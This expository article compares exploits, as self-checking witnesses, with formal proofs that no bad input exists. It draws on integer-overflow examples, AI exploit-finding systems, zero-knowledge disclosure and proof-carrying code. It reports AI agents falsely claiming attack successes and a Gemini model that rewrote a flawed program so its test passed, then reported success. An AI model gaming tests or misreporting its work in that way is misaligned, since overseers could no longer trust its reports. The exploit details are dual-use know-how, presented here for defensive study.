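# Exploits as Self-Certifying Witnesses and Proofs That Vulnerabilities Are Absent

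## Two claims about a program: a bad input exists, or none does

Much of computer security depends on whether anyone can make a program do something its owner meant to rule out. An attacker can show that this is possible with an exploit, a concrete input or sequence of actions that makes the program misbehave. Anyone who doubts the exploit can run it and see. A defender who believes the program is safe has no single input that would show it. Even if a thousand tests find no problem, some inputs remain untried, and being certain about those requires a proof, an argument that covers every possible input. AI systems now produce both exploits and proofs in quantity, so it matters how the two compare.

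### The terms

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. Its input is whatever reaches it from outside, such as a file, a network message, a password, or even the order and timing of a user's requests. As the program runs, it passes through states. Each state consists of the contents of the program's memory and the point it has reached in its instructions. A bad state is one the program must never reach. Writing outside a buffer, the block of memory reserved for some piece of data, counts as bad in almost every program. Granting access without a password is bad in a payroll system but fine on a public website, so someone has to decide on a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do.

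A vulnerability is a flaw that lets some input drive the program into a bad state, and an exploit uses the flaw to get there. Exploits can take very different forms. *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979), an article by a US Air Force officer who took part in officially sanctioned break-ins, describes an IBM 370 that printed every user's password after the team requested the password file by name in a single command. Another system, Multics, checked whether a user had permission for a request before carrying it out, and the team exploited the timing by changing the request between the two steps.

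A system that searches for exploits unattended must detect after each run whether it has found one. The usual search method is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to look for failures. The survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) defines a bug oracle as a program that determines whether a given run violates a specific security policy. Early fuzzers used a crude oracle that checked whether the program crashed. The expected behavior need not be an explicit rule. In hardware testing, according to *SoK: You Find What You Seek* (2026), it may be implicit in a reference model or in a comparison between two executions that should agree.

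Every oracle detects only some kinds of bugs. Most fuzzers for web browsers rely on memory sanitizers, which watch for illegal memory accesses and cannot detect logic bugs, as *SoK: Taxonomizing the Low-Level Attack Surface of Modern Web Browsers* (2026) points out. A memory sanitizer would presumably have reported nothing when the IBM 370 printed its passwords, since printing a file requires no illegal memory access.

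The defender's counterpart to the bug oracle is the proof checker, a small program that confirms every step of a proof by rule. It can do this because a machine-checked proof is written in a formal language with every step spelled out. The checker can check a proof without any record of how it was found, just as a bug oracle can test an input without any record of how it was found. Exploits and proofs are therefore both certificates, because each lets a second party check a claim without redoing the search that led to it.

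### The two formulas

Let Bad(P, x) stand for "program P, run on input x, reaches a bad state". The attacker's claim is existential, meaning that there is at least one such input:

∃x Bad(P, x)

The defender's claim is universal. Every input leaves the program in good order:

∀x ¬Bad(P, x)

The two formulas are negations of each other, so once P, the set of inputs and the meaning of "bad" are fixed, exactly one of them is true, whether or not anybody knows which. They differ in what it takes to prove them. A single value of x that makes Bad(P, x) true proves the first formula. Logicians call such a value a witness, and here the witness is the exploit. The second formula requires Bad(P, x) to be false for every x, so finding one value that makes it false does almost nothing to prove it.

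A universal claim about real software can be quite short. The 2026 post *who watches the watchers* discusses a compression library written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It quotes one of the library's theorems: for every array of bytes smaller than 1 gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing the array gives back the original. The post's author also had an AI agent fuzz the library for more than 105 million runs, but these could not cover every input, since there are about 4.3 billion arrays of just four bytes.

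### A length check with four bad inputs

Suppose a program receives messages over a network. Each message begins with a 16-bit number n, from 0 to 65,535, which gives the length in bytes of the data that follows. The program writes a 4-byte header at the start of a 256-byte buffer, then copies in the n bytes of data, so it needs n + 4 bytes of room. Before copying anything, it checks that n + 4 is at most 256.

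The check would always work with ordinary arithmetic, but the program also stores the sum in 16 bits, which can hold no number above 65,535. A sum of 65,536 rolls over to 0, like a car's odometer.

| Length n | True value of n + 4 | Value the program stores | Check | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 252 | 256 | 256 | passes | data fits exactly |
| 253 | 257 | 257 | fails | program rejects the message |
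| 65,531 | 65,535 | 65,535 | fails | program rejects the message |
| 65,532 | 65,536 | 0 | passes | copy runs 65,280 bytes past the end |
| 65,535 | 65,539 | 3 | passes | copy runs 65,283 bytes past the end |

If a write outside the buffer is the bad state, then Bad(P, n) holds exactly when the true sum, n + 4, exceeds 256 but the stored sum, (n + 4) mod 65,536, does not. Only the lengths 65,532, 65,533, 65,534 and 65,535 satisfy both conditions. The vulnerability is the addition that wraps around, and a message carrying any of these lengths is an exploit.

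A tester who picks lengths at random hits a bad one with probability 4/65,536, or 1 in 16,384. If the length and the sum are widened to 32 bits, there are still four bad lengths, at the very top of the range. But there are now 4,294,967,296 candidates, so a random pick finds a bad one about once in a billion tries. A million random tests would almost certainly expose the flaw in the 16-bit program but would miss it in the 32-bit one about 999 times in 1,000. Somebody who reads the code and wonders about wraparound will find the flaw equally fast in either program. How hard the exploit is to find therefore depends on how the search is done, but whether ∃x Bad(P, x) is true does not.

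The program is easy to repair by comparing n directly with 252, which leaves no sum to overflow. A few lines of reasoning can then cover every length at once.

### Dijkstra's remark

Programmers usually credit the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra with the observation that tests can establish that a bad input exists but never that none does. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) stated as a corollary that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...".

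The remark is a corollary of an argument that retellings mostly leave out. A computer at his university had a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, and although one multiplication took only tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. The demand is stricter in security because an attacker chooses the input, and will send the 65,532 bytes that an ordinary user of the length-checking program may never send.

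Later in 1970, in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra compared a failing run to the single counterexample that disproves a mathematical conjecture. He complained that everyone accepts the strength of the counterexample, yet a programmer whose program fails will protest that it was only a very special case. He also warned that random sampling would miss whole classes of critical cases, and the four lengths are one such class.

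Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that testing every input can prove a function correct if it has finitely many inputs. In the 16-bit example, a computer can test all 65,536 lengths in moments, and if the repaired program handles them all correctly, no bad length exists. At a million runs a second, testing every length would take a little over an hour for the 32-bit version and about 585,000 years for a 64-bit version.

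Even the easy case relies on more than testing. A message consists of a length and some data, and 252 bytes of data can take 2²⁰¹⁶ different values, a number with 607 digits. The tester can ignore the data only because the tester can see from the code that the check never reads it. Dijkstra likewise concluded that a black box can only be sampled, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the mechanism's internal structure to establish that if certain cases work, all the others must too. He was therefore arguing against testing that ignores how the program is built, a narrower target than the slogan suggests, and for writing programs whose structure makes the reasoning short.

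Larger programs are also harder to get entirely right. Dijkstra estimated that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the chance that all of them are correct is about pᴺ. For 500 components that are each 99 percent likely to be correct, that chance is less than 1 percent. The estimate assumes that faults are independent, which they rarely are, but it helps explain why someone looking for one flaw in a large system can be optimistic.

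### One hole against all of them

Security practitioners have their own version of this point, which Schell published in 1979. The designer must try to find and patch all the holes, while the enemy needs to find and exploit only one that remains. Schell called this "a rather unbalanced contest". In every evaluation he had joined, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. After Honeywell corrected all the flaws that the team had reported in Multics, the team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

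The sentence, the best-known complaint about the defender's position, is a criticism of attacking a system, patching the flaws found and declaring it secure when the testers run out of ideas. Schell thought this approach would fail, and that testing every possible attack program was no better because it would take longer than the sun will last. He thought a proof could change the defender's position. He wanted a security kernel, a small piece of software that controls all access to information and follows a precise mathematical specification. An evaluator would then need to verify only that the kernel matches the specification, without considering the nearly endless list of possible attacks.

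The adage is still used outside that context. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) repeats it in nearly the same terms, as a reason to expect AI to favor attackers in the short run. Both the old and new versions conflate three kinds of effort that can change independently.

The attacker and the defender each have to find a certificate, check it, and act on the result. For the length check, the attacker has to find 65,532 or one of its neighbors, and the defender has to find a proof that the repaired program is safe. Checking the exploit takes one run under a memory-error detector, and checking the proof takes one pass of a proof checker. To act on the result, the attacker must get the message to a machine that runs the program. The defender must change the check, make sure that nothing else broke, and replace every copy in use, because a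 proof about the repaired program doesn't protect anyone still running the old one.

In Schell's contest, one side finds and patches vulnerabilities while the other finds and exploits them, and neither side's task includes checking. Acting on a finding is often the slow part. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a fix. Anthropic also distinguished finding from acting when it presented Mythos Preview, an AI model that is good at discovering vulnerabilities. Runtime's *Anthropic teases the potential of Mythos Preview* quotes the company as calling the relative ease of finding flaws, compared with the difficulty of fixing them, a major challenge for cybersecurity.

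Guo and colleagues also observe that mistakes are more serious for defenders than for attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails can easily adjust it and try again, but a faulty patch may take down the service it was meant to protect, so machine-written repairs need verification before deployment. This is a reason to think that an easy, trustworthy check helps the defender more, contrary to the adage.

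Saghir's April 2026 essay, *The verification asymmetry*, starts from the two formulas and argues that easy checking favors attackers, largely because AI systems learn fastest where a machine can score their output. A team that had tried Mythos Preview was more optimistic in a statement carried the same month by LWN (2026), a Linux news site. It expected attackers to lose their long-term advantage once all discoveries became cheap, but that prediction is about finding vulnerabilities, while Saghir's argument is about checking claims. Saghir also describes the defender's claim as one that nobody can check. This is true of testing but not of the small example above, where trying every length, or reading a short proof, checks the universal claim completely. He allows for formal proof but doubts that it scales. If he is right, easier checking mostly helps attackers. If proofs can scale to the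 programs that people actually attack, defenders get a certificate that is as easy to check as an exploit and rules out every bad input.

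## When an exploit proves its own claim, and when it does not

The comparison between exploits and proofs assumes that an exploit really is easy to check. For the program with the faulty length check, it is. Suppose someone sends a colleague a message that begins with the length 65,532, and claims that it makes the program write outside its buffer. The colleague can settle the matter in five steps:

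1. Take the input exactly as it arrived, ignoring any explanation that came with it.
2. Obtain the target, meaning the same version of the program, and compile it with a memory-error detector, which adds a check to every read and write.
3. Run the program and send it the message.
4. Observe the effect. The message passes the faulty length check, and the 253rd byte of data lands just past the end of the buffer.
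5. Read the verdict. The detector, which is the bug oracle here, stops the program and reports an illegal write.

This doesn't depend on the author's honesty or skill. A fuzzer that found the message by chance would have the same exploit as an expert, and an author who blamed the copying loop instead of the addition would still have a working one. The colleague doesn't need a model of the system either, because the result of a run reflects what the real compiler and processor do. Anyone who reasons about the code instead has to assume how the compiler translates it and how the processor adds 16-bit numbers, and a wrong assumption invalidates the argument.

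The colleague still needs the right target and an oracle that reports correctly, and the effect must be one the owner wanted to rule out. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

### A crash in a harness and an attack on a real system

Suppose the owner repairs the program so that it checks n against 252 before passing n to a separate copying routine. A tester then writes a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test, and uses it to call the copying routine directly with n = 300. The routine writes outside the buffer, and the detector reports this accurately. But no message can cause this write, because the repaired check rejects 300 before the routine runs. The test proves that some input makes the routine write outside the buffer, but the owner wanted to know whether some message makes the whole program do so.

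*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes proofs of vulnerability from proofs of exploitability. A proof of vulnerability is an executable test in which a bug oracle detects that code, run in isolation, violates a security property. A proof of exploitability shows end to end that an attacker gains a capability against a deployed system, such as running code, reading files or bypassing a login. Given only a proof of vulnerability, an expert must still work out whether the bug is exploitable, because the harness may have privileges that no attacker has, other defenses may block the attack, and some bugs, such as a read one byte past the end of a buffer, are of little use alone.

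A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built a system that tries to produce both a test that crashes a program and a working attack on it. The system scans source code for patterns resembling known vulnerabilities, using search queries written by a language model. For each candidate, an AI agent writes a test and runs it on a copy of the program designed to crash as soon as the program breaks the relevant rule. The agent also attacks a full deployment of the software over a network, and a separate program, the exploitability oracle, checks whether the attack worked.

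To test whether an attacker can read files, the oracle puts a fresh random secret in a file on the target and accepts the attack only if the agent returns the secret. To test whether an attacker can run code, it puts a script on the target that writes a secret to a certain file when run, and afterwards checks that file for the secret. An agent can't pass such a test just by claiming that the attack worked. If the secret has 128 random bits, a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries.

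This approach also works for flaws that memory-error detectors miss. In one of the team's examples, telnetd, a remote login program, passed a user-supplied name to the computer's login program without sanitizing it. An attacker could include an option in the name that skips the password, and so take full control of more than 212,000 devices exposed to the internet. The attack causes no memory error, but an oracle that checks only whether an outsider can run code on the machine would detect it without any information about the flaw.

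Shakevsky and colleagues tried the system on 66 known vulnerabilities, of which it detected 64. They then ran it on 50 widely used open-source projects totaling 136 million lines of code.

| Project | Candidates | Proofs of vulnerability | Proofs of exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM (runs AI models) | 251 | 56 | 49 |
| OpenBSD (operating system) | 4,118 | 190 | 65 |
| FreeBSD (operating system) | 3,828 | 180 | 3 |
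| QEMU (emulates computers) | 460 | 36 | 0 |
| All 50 projects | 17,574 | 1,212 | 510 |

Overall there were 42 proofs of exploitability for every 100 proofs of vulnerability, but the ratio ranged from zero for QEMU to 100 percent for several projects not in the table. QEMU's 36 bugs may still be exploitable. As the team stresses, a rejected attack shows only that this particular attack failed, and a better agent might have succeeded. The 510 successes are stronger evidence, though so far they have been checked mainly by the oracles. The team picked 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and has received 12 CVE identifiers, the catalog numbers for publicly tracked vulnerabilities.

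Unlike a simple crash, a proof of exploitability also relies on a laboratory deployment as a model of deployments elsewhere. An AI agent sets up that deployment, choosing versions, features and options. If it turns on a feature that everybody else leaves off, the attack works only on a system nobody runs. The team therefore reviewed every environment and oracle by hand. This review is still worthwhile because people check each capability's oracle and each configuration's environment only once, and can then use them to test any number of attacks.

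### Unreliable and faked demonstrations

Some exploits work only occasionally. Schell's team had to change its request to Multics at exactly the right moment, and an attacker who misses that moment sees nothing unusual. If such an exploit succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, a colleague who runs it once will probably conclude that it is bogus, but an attacker who can try 100 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent. Because the timing is part of the input, one success proves that some combination of message and timing leads to a bad state, and repeated failures do not rule out such a combination.

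Other exploits depend on an environment that a tester can't easily reproduce. Shakevsky and colleagues mention targets that need special hardware or another company's login service, and warn that an inaccurate copy can make a harmless bug look exploitable, or the reverse.

A video of an attack, a log file or a program that prints "success" proves very little, because its author can fake it. AI agents have made this a practical concern, since they often announce successes that never happened. In *ULYSSES*, Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026) gave agents test cases from a standard collection of small web programs, some vulnerable and some not, and compared the agents' claims of success with the known answers. Only 19 percent of a simple agent's claims were correct, compared with 42 percent for a more elaborate agent that explored several lines of attack before reporting.

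One of the attack scripts that the team reproduces helps explain such figures. It returns "true" for any response that lacks one particular error message, so even a "page not found" notice would count as a successful attack. The script does contain a working exploit, which makes the target connect to a waiting program called a listener, and that connection is the real evidence that the attack succeeded.

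Ulysses, the team's system for attacking web applications, uses an oracle that the agent cannot influence to judge whether an attack succeeded. The agent works on one machine, while the target, the oracle and the listeners run on another. Network rules keep the agent's machine from reaching the listeners, so any connection to them must have come from the target. The oracle recognizes eight effects, including reading a planted file, changing a chosen database record and obtaining an administrator's session. It reports whether a submission matches without revealing the right answer. Oke and colleagues put the precision of this arrangement at 100 percent "by construction", a figure that follows from the design and depends on the isolation between the machines.

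On 25 real web applications with published vulnerabilities, Ulysses produced working exploits for 10 when the agent received the public advisory, which names the affected component but gives no method of attack. It produced 4 with no advisory and 3 with only the warnings of an automatic code scanner. One of the applications, rConfig, let a logged-in user download any file on the server by putting "../" in a file name. With neither the advisory nor the scanner's warnings, the agent found the faulty code but then came across a routine that protects other parts of the application, and never established that the faulty page was open to attack. With either one, it exploited the vulnerability. The vulnerability was present each time, so the failed attempt reflected the agent's limits and was not evidence that rConfig was safe.

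An oracle of this kind confirms that the effect occurred but cannot identify which flaw produced it, a limitation Oke and colleagues acknowledge. The difference matters to a defender who wants to know which flaw to fix, though not to an attacker. An agent sent to test one vulnerability may get in through another and still receive credit, so when the agent had a particular flaw to test, the team also checked that the successful request matched it.

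### Flaws that set off no detector

All these oracles rely on an effect that somebody specified in advance. This is easy for memory errors, because the same rule applies to every program. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) contrasts such rules with those that belong to a single program, like "every voter can only vote once". Violations of a program's own rules are usually called logic bugs. If a database returns 41 rows instead of 42, it doesn't crash or leak a secret, so only someone who knows the right answer can see the error.

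Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports an attempt to find such bugs with AI models. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that had come to light between 2016 and 2026, nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png and four in two compression programs. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (2026) reports that the model received the faulty source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs for each bug. An input succeeded if the faulty and repaired programs produced different output.

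The team compared four methods, all using the model Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, guesses where it might go wrong and tests the guess. Informal correctness proofs are arguments in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and a point where the argument breaks down is a likely bug. The other two methods combine the model with older tools, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Symbolic execution works out what a program does with unknown values, then solves for values that lead to a given point. In the blind trials the model had to work out the program's rules from the code, while in the informed trials the researchers gave it the rule that the bug violates.

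| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution with a model | 0 | 13 by reading the code; the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing with a model | 0 | 1 |

The gap between the columns suggests that much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the rule. Once the model had the rule, the two methods that rely on reading had little trouble finding an input that breaks it. Newer models are also better at inferring rules. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

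Automatic scoring was possible in the experiment only because the bugs had already been fixed. Comparing a faulty program with its repaired version makes an excellent oracle, but a repaired version exists only after somebody has recognized the behavior as a bug and decided what should happen instead. The same researchers also found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, Linux's eBPF verifier and a project called Caliptra. An unreported bug has no repaired version to compare with. Running the input shows only what the program does, so the finder must also state the rule that the program breaks and persuade someone that the program should follow it.

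### When people disagree about what counts as a flaw

Sometimes an exploit does not prove its own claim. According to Shakevsky and colleagues, maintainers may dismiss a real vulnerability as out of scope or harmless while attackers are already using it. Their example is ShadowRay, a series of attacks on Ray, which spreads AI workloads over many machines. Ray is designed to run its users' code, so showing that somebody can run code on it does not settle whether it has a flaw. That depends on who was supposed to have access, and on whether Ray or the network around it was responsible for keeping others out.

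Few projects have written down precisely what their software is meant to withstand. The Berkeley team found no such statement for its 50 targets, so it had AI agents infer one from the documentation. Every verdict of "exploitable" therefore depends partly on a guess about which users the owners trust.

A working exploit is always self-certifying to the attacker. Someone who wants to run a cryptocurrency miner on other people's computers knows the attack has worked when the coins arrive, whether or not the maintainers agree that anything went wrong. A defender can treat the exploit as proof only if they share the attacker's definition of the bad state. They nearly always do for memory errors and stolen passwords. For the rules of a particular program, the defender needs a specification, or at least the part of it that the exploit violates.

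### Convincing people without handing over the exploit

Even a perfect exploit convinces only people who can run it, and they can also use it in an attack. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for someone who finds a vulnerability. Telling the public may harm the program's users, but telling only the vendor lets the vendor ignore the problem and leaves users unaware that they are at risk.

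A zero-knowledge proof offers a way out. It lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh (2026), in *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs*, set out the standard definition. A relation pairs a public statement with a private witness that makes it true. For an exploit, the statement is "some input drives this program into a bad state", with the program and the bad state spelled out, and the witness is the input. A secure system has three properties:

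- Completeness means that an honest prover always convinces the verifier.
- Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement.
- Zero-knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the witness except that it exists.

In one family of such proofs, the prover writes out the run as a table with one row for each step of the program. The processor's rules become equations between neighboring rows, and all the equations hold only if every step follows correctly from the one before. The prover then encodes the table so that a single false row corrupts much of the encoding, commits to the result cryptographically so that later changes can be detected, and opens a few randomly chosen places for inspection. Random numbers mixed into the table keep these places from revealing the input. If a false table fails at least half of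 all possible spot checks, its chance of passing 100 independent ones is below 1 in 10³⁰. The prover can derive the random choices from a hash of the committed table, so no verifier has to be present and anyone can check the finished proof later. According to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), checking can take milliseconds even when the original computation took hours.

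Cuéllar and colleagues produced such proofs for real vulnerabilities in older versions of widely used software, including Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that leaked data. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh list exploit disclosure among the main applications of zero-knowledge systems for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts. Ethereum suits this purpose unusually well because every node computes the same result from the same public state, so nobody can object that the attack would work only in the prover's test environment.

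A zero-knowledge proof hides the input but reveals that one exists, so it protects an exploit only as long as the input is hard for other people to find. It would not protect the exploit for the 16-bit length check, because anyone who learns that a bad length exists can find it by trying all 65,536 values.

Google ran into this limit in 2026, after its researchers had designed quantum circuits, the step-by-step instructions for a quantum computer, that would reduce the resources needed to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof so that others could verify its claims. According to Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, the proof establishes that Google has a circuit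 of the stated size that correctly performs the central operation, adding two points on the curve, for 9,024 pseudo-randomly chosen inputs. This is a test result in Dijkstra's sense and does not show that the circuit is correct for other inputs, although an attacker could probably tolerate a circuit that occasionally fails.

*Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that the circuits stayed secret for about two months before other researchers reproduced and improved them. Craig Gidney, one of the scientists behind the original work, writes that the team had not expected the secret to last the year. Elliptic curve circuits use the same adders and multipliers as many other circuits, so anyone who publishes a better multiplier gives away part of the secret. Keeping it would have meant withholding that work too.

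Two weeks after Google published its proof, the security company Trail of Bits presented one that appeared to beat it on every measure. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had no better circuit and had exploited bugs in Google's prover code. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims stood. Before the fix, though, a dishonest prover could have convinced the public of a circuit that didn't exist, which soundness is supposed to prevent.

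A zero-knowledge proof can show that an exploit works without revealing it, but the verifier must trust far more code than someone who runs the exploit directly. Google's proof used a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that proves ordinary programs were executed correctly. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) treats each stage of such a system as a separate trust assumption. In one example from *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), the compiler mistranslates the program and the machine produces a valid proof about a computation nobody intended. In September 2026, a payment system called Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal because of a bug in the underlying proof software, even though Payy's own rules were correct.

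### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. The companies offered no public certificate. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods.

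Very few people can therefore check the claim, including the researchers with access and the US government, to which both companies reported the weaknesses. Everyone else, including nearly all academic cryptographers and the operators of the affected systems, has nothing they can run to check it.

The companies have not said whether or how officials checked the findings. The possible checks depend on what the weaknesses allow. If they make it practical to recover private keys, a challenge like those in Antiproof would be enough. An official creates a fresh key pair, keeps the private key and hands over the public one. If the private key comes back, the official knows that the attack works without having learned anything about the method. However, according to the statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, which may mean that a full attack still takes too much computation.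 In that case, the companies would have no recovered key to show, only a claim that an attack needs fewer steps than anyone thought. To check that claim, an expert would have to read the mathematics or test the method on keys much shorter than the real ones.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle have let outsiders check as well, but the public statement it proves would have to name the broken algorithm, or at least a short list that includes it. The companies evidently considered even the name too dangerous. What they did publish already narrows the search for the weaknesses by revealing that they exist, that they are mathematical rather than mistakes in particular programs, and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look. The companies themselves point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

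The public has to rely on testimony, which an exploit normally makes unnecessary. The testimony is fairly strong. Two competitors report similar findings, and both have moved their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive if they were bluffing. But testimony is a poor guide to how serious the problem is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2 the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat, but that in a joint statement the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings rattled markets. System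 operators can at least act without seeing the evidence, because the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and operators can replace the old algorithms without knowing how they fail.

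## How a proof shows that no bad input exists

The owner of the repaired length-checking program wants to know that no message can make it write outside its buffer. The program now compares n directly with 252, so the proof needs only two cases to cover every length. If n is greater than 252, the program rejects the message and copies nothing. If n is at most 252, then n + 4 is at most 256, so the header and the data fit in the buffer.

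These two sentences can cover all 65,536 lengths because n stands for any of them, and every length falls under one of the two cases. If we prove a statement about n while assuming only that n is a possible length, a rule of logic lets us conclude that the statement holds for all lengths. The same two sentences would work for a 64-bit length, which has far too many values to try. They also cover all possible contents of the data, because the argument doesn't depend on them.

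The argument fails at one step when applied to the original program. The old check ensures that the stored sum is at most 256, but the proof requires the true sum to be at most 256. The two sums are equal only if n is at most 65,531, which the program doesn't guarantee. The step fails for lengths 65,532 to 65,535, which are exactly the exploits. A failed proof can therefore lead directly to a bad input, which is how the informal proofs in Anthropic's logic-bug experiment worked.

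### An invariant for the copying loop

The two sentences take for granted that the program copies n bytes into the n places after the header. A loop does the copying, and loops often run one step too far:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[4 + i] = data[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The buffer's positions run from 0 to 255, so a write is bad if 4 + i is more than 255. To cover every pass through the loop, the proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true each time the program arrives at the "while" line. Here the invariant is

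0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 252

and the proof has three parts:

1. The invariant is true at the start. At that point i is 0, n cannot be negative, and the program reaches the loop only if n is at most 252.
2. Each pass preserves it. The program makes another pass only if i is less than n. Both are whole numbers, so i + 1 is at most n, and n itself does not change.
3. It excludes the bad state. During a pass, i is less than n and n is at most 252, so i is at most 251. The write therefore lands somewhere from position 4 to position 255.

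The first part shows that the invariant holds when execution first reaches the loop, and the second shows that if it holds at one arrival, it also holds at the next, however many there are. No sum in the loop exceeds 255, so none can wrap around.

Checking these steps is easy, but somebody had to think of the invariant. The obvious candidate, "i is at most 252", is true on every arrival, but the second part of the proof fails for it. If i were 252 and n were 300, the next pass would make i 253. No run reaches that state, but the candidate doesn't exclude it, so the invariant must also include the condition that n is at most 252.

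### Accepting a proof from a stranger

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, turned this kind of reasoning into a way to accept programs from people one doesn't trust. Suppose an operating system lets users supply packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic they want, and runs the filters inside its own memory for speed. A malicious filter could do great damage there. Necula's solution has the following steps:

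1. The operating system's owner publishes a safety policy, which sets out the permitted operations and the conditions for each.
2. The filter's author works out a logical formula from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and sends the code with its loop invariants and the proof.
4. The operating system works out the formula again from the code it received, and a proof checker confirms that the proof establishes that formula.

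Necula's main example is an assembly routine that adds up a list of numbers. One half of its formula corresponds to the first part of the proof above. The other half requires that each pass preserve the invariant and that the invariant imply the desired result at the end.

The proof checker compares each step with a fixed list of rules. If a proof assumed that n is even and then concluded something about all n, the checker would reject that step. The checker never has to invent invariants, and Necula considers inventing them the main difficulty in producing proofs. A plain version of his checker fits in a couple of pages of code.

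Whoever writes a proof need not be trustworthy, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense, since the checker will reject the proof and the model will have to try again. If an attacker alters the code or the proof in transit, the checker usually rejects the result, and any altered code it accepts still obeys the policy.

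The fourth step prevents a subtler kind of cheating, which is to supply a proof about a different program. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay on the pitfalls of machine-checked proofs, describes a similar case in testing. An early version of Google's Gemini was asked to write a test for a deliberately flawed sorting program, but it rewrote the program correctly, tested the new version and reported success. In Necula's scheme, a proof about another program fails because the operating system derives the formula from the code it is about to run.

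*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) applies the same idea to single answers. A certifying algorithm returns a witness with each answer, and a simple checker confirms that the witness proves the answer correct. The paper's first example is testing whether the points of a network can be colored red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If they can, the coloring is the witness.

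A "no" answer is a universal claim that every possible coloring fails. For 100 points there are 2¹⁰⁰ colorings, about 10³⁰. Yet three points that are all joined to one another can be enough to rule them all out. If the first is red and the second green, the third has the same color as one of them. Any closed path with an odd number of lines also rules out every coloring. The checker only has to confirm that the lines exist and that their number is odd. The user doesn't need to know the harder theorem that every uncolorable network contains such a path.

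McConnell and colleagues also regard a formal correctness proof as a witness, one that covers every input. They recommend certifying algorithms mainly for cases where such a proof isn't feasible. An ordinary witness certifies only one answer, but its checker can be very short. In a software library two of them developed, a 280-line program for pairing up points in a network has a 26-line checker.

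### What has to be right for a checked proof to hold

A defender who accepts a checked proof still relies on its trusted base: the checker, the specification, and the model of the machine and its surroundings. Lean, the language of the compression library, is a good example because AI systems now write very large proofs in it. Its checker is a small component called the kernel.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For an honest author, the check marks the editor shows once the kernel accepts a proof are usually enough. A reader can also list the axioms, the statements the proof assumes without proving. This reveals any gaps the author marked with the placeholder "sorry".

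Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean accepted. An extra entry in the proof's list of axioms reveals the problem by showing that the proof runs compiled code and takes the result as true. This adds the compiler to the trusted base.

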